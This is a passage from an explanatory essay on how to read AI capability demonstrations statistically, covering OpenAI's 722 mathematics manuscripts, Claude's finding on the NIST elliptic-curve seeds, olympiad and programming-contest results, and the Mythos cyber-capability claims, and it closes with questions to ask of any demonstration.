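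An average over many tasks is harder to interpret. A model that averages 30% might have a 30% chance on every task, or it might always solve the same 30% of tasks and never the others. Extra tries help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, mentions that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, when it had eight tries at each. That score is consistent with any success rate per try from 1 − 0.8^(1/8), or 2.8%, if every problem was equally hard for the model, to 20%, if it always solved the same fifth of the problems and never the others.

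### What 722 manuscripts prove

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems, it is too hard to efficiently compute even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible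 to read without help from AI. That makes the proof hard to learn from, but no less valid. Even if the model had failed at all of the other problems, it would still have proved the conjecture.

A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code. A reader then needs to check that the code states the original problem, which is usually a much shorter job. For example, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

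Leech and colleagues also count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, so this kind of success needs no statistics.

A proof can establish that an improvement exists even if the improvement is tiny. Another of the manuscripts shows how to calculate a Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in less than the n log n time that had been the limit since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time as n times log n to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999, and doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice. Mathematicians care about the result because it breaks a barrier. Someone who wants faster software needs to know the size of the gain, much as a forecaster needs to know the size of a capability gap as well as its direction.

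All three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts are not independent trials, just as games played by a tired champion in the same week are not. The release also includes a proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

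Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, an error rate of 0.4%, but that was after one day, when mathematicians had read very little. Leech and colleagues list another 14 manuscripts that OpenAI had repaired by 10 October. The risk is concentrated in the manuscripts without Lean code, because a sign error in the proof is no longer a serious worry for results that have passed the Lean check. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 formalised main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%.

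### What only the denominator tells

The number of problems tried is needed to estimate how likely the model was to solve another one, though not to check the proofs. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. By OpenAI's count, as Leech and colleagues report it, 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. Using the 722 manuscripts instead of the 372 problems would roughly double the 9.3% figure, but it would count many problems more than once.

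With 4,000 trials, luck matters much less than it does in a five-game match. The 95% margin of error around the 9.3% success rate is less than one percentage point. But that margin applies to new problems only if they come from the same source as the 4,000, and the success rate can vary a lot with the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the success rate on that list is 18%, about twice the overall rate. They also mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The lower figure in October doesn't mean that the model had become worse, since it may have faced different problems.

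The published totals also don't show whether the model would solve the same problems again. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Suppose the model made one attempt at each problem. If it had a 9.3% chance on every problem, five attempts at each would produce results on 39% of them, or about 1,500. If it always succeeded on the same 372, four more attempts would add nothing. OpenAI could test which case is closer to the truth by rerunning the model on 100 of the problems it failed to solve. With a 9.3% chance on each, it would expect about nine new results.

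The denominator also changes the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That figure describes the results, not the failures. If each failed attempt used the same amount, OpenAI spent about 11 times as much for every problem with a result:

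4,000/372 × 3 hours ≈ 32 hours

That is about $1,100 to $11,000, far below the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on solving the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. Some results cost more than the average. Leech and colleagues note that the 7/8 result did not come from the standard procedure, and infer that it took much more than three hours.

The success rate was 9.3% on a list made up entirely of open problems. Every human attempt to settle them had failed, so no mathematician had achieved a higher rate on the same list.

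Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that outsiders know nothing about the model's failure rate, its design or the procedure. The objection about the failure rate is overstated, because OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried. His stronger objection is that nobody can tell from the release how well the model would do outside mathematics. All 4,000 trials were in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check much of the work. More trials of the same kind would not measure how the model does on tasks without such a check.

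### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a single result that can be judged without knowing how many attempts were made. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic, rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a backdoor. Others had searched for the seeds' origin by following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase.

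Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* describes how an internal Claude model found the origin of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock, which makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

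It doesn't matter how many wrong explanations Claude tried before it found the right one. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible values. If Claude had tested a trillion wrong explanations, the chance that any of them would reproduce a given seed exactly is about 1 in 10³⁶. In the example of ten teams playing five-game matches, ten attempts were enough to make an impressive score likely by luck alone, but no feasible number of attempts would make an exact match likely by luck here.

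The result is weaker evidence about Claude than about the seeds. It shows that Claude can solve a puzzle of this kind, but one success is compatible with almost any success rate on similar puzzles. The half hour also covers only the successful search. If a model needs half an hour per attempt and succeeds in one attempt out of ten, it takes five hours on average to succeed.

### Contests with one, six or ten problems

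Contest organisers publish all the problems, so readers know how many a score is out of. The number is often very small; the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, has six problems.

Early in 2025, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem, according to the FrontierMath post. That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems. The Decoder reports that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs at 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. One point fewer would have meant silver, but the model's ability would have been the same, just as Deep Blue would have been the same machine if Kasparov had drawn the sixth game in 1997.

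The organisers choose easy, medium and hard problems on purpose, so the six problems are not really a random sample of similar ones. If they were, the exact 95% interval for the model's success rate would run from 36% to 99.6%. The score describes well how the model did in that year's contest, but it is a rough guide to how the model would do in another.

Google's model also reached gold level in 2025, with the same score. This second result adds less evidence than the first because both systems faced the same six problems. If those happened to suit AI models, both companies benefited.

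OpenAI's model followed the rules for students, but this did not make their resources equal. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to the company statement quoted by Willison. A member of the OpenAI team told Scientific American that they had extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains. The time limit gives little indication of how much computing the model used. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a commentary on both results, describes OpenAI's statement that it had used only general-purpose techniques as the most impressive part. The score cannot confirm that statement, because a model built only for olympiads could have earned the same 35 points.

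The AtCoder World Tour Finals of July 2025 had an even smaller sample. In the contest that OpenAI's system entered, it and 12 invited programmers worked for ten hours on a single optimisation problem. A human won and the system came second. One of two equally strong competitors would still finish ahead of the other, so the order of the top two is almost no evidence of who is stronger. The system's finish ahead of the other 11 programmers is only slightly better evidence, because if all 13 competitors had been equally strong, it would still have had a 2/13 (15%) chance of finishing in the top two. The result does support the "can" claim that an AI system could compete with elite programmers on a long problem.

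In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the answers, so a model could not have learned them from the literature. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, which prevents the company from reporting only the problems that went well. But The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the attempts a "chaotic sprint" and reports that staff broke the rules by prompting the model as it worked. The submissions therefore measured what the model could do with expert help. OpenAI later said that it could now handle such problems with a simple prompting strategy.

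The Washington Post covered a second round of the test later in 2026. Like a rematch, a new set of problems helps show whether the first score was typical. The samples are still small. If a model solves all ten problems in a round, the method used for shutouts puts its success rate at 74% or higher.

### How big a jump was Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Restricting access meant giving up sales, which makes the claim more believable, but the announcement was also excellent publicity.

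That June, Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index, published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. On that measure, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. The review did not find a clear practical gain in the model's ability to discover flaws.

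Exploitation is much easier to measure than discovery. A tester can give several models the same list of known flaws and count how many each one turns into a working attack. There is no such list for discovery, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains. If a new model finds 100 flaws, an older one might have found 90 of them, or only five, with the same time and money. The flaws should be fixed either way, but testers would have to run the older model on the same code, within the same limits, to learn how much the new one improved.

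A seven-month lead means that a capability arrived seven months earlier than the trend predicted, which doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up. To find out whether it has, forecasters need to see whether later models keep the lead or fall back to the old trend.

### What to ask of a demonstration

1. How many attempts did the developer make? In August 2026 OpenAI presented solutions to ten open problems. Willison (2026) understood the cost to be less than $2,000 for each, and noticed that the company had not mentioned how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would be a success rate of 2%. If that is right, and each attempt cost $2,000, the price was $100,000 per solution. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major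 Open Mathematics Problems* can also be read as $2,000 for all ten together, which would make both figures ten times smaller.

2. Who chose the task, and when? A developer that tries many tasks and then announces the successes creates a selection effect. The best protection is for an outsider to set the task beforehand. Valsorda offered his bounty three years before Claude claimed it, and the First Proof mathematicians wrote their problems without knowing which ones a model would find easy. OpenAI's ten August problems were hard by a reasonable standard, since none had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, but thousands of other open problems would also have met that standard.

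3. What help did the model have? Help can include hints, tools, computing power and people who tidy up the answer. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search for cryptographic weaknesses with Mythos Preview, and that one of its prompts told the model "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Somebody was evidently reading the output and sending the model back to work. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), but only one agent for nearly all of the October results. Those are demonstrations of different abilities, even if the same model produced both. For the October release, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot judge how much guidance the others contained.

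4. Compared with whom? The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who had proved the 7/8 result would receive "an instant Fields Medal". That is a fair comparison of single achievements, because mathematicians are also famous for their best theorems and rarely publish their failures. It is not a comparison of success rates. For that, people and models would need to work on the same problems with a stated budget. An older model is often the more useful comparison, since it shows what has changed.

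5. Can somebody else repeat it? Anyone can run the Lean code from October again, and Valsorda could rebuild the seeds. Both repeat the result without repeating the performance, because nobody outside the companies could use the models. An advisory group of mathematicians asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October results. Outsiders could then run it several times on problems of their own choosing and count the failures as well as the successes.
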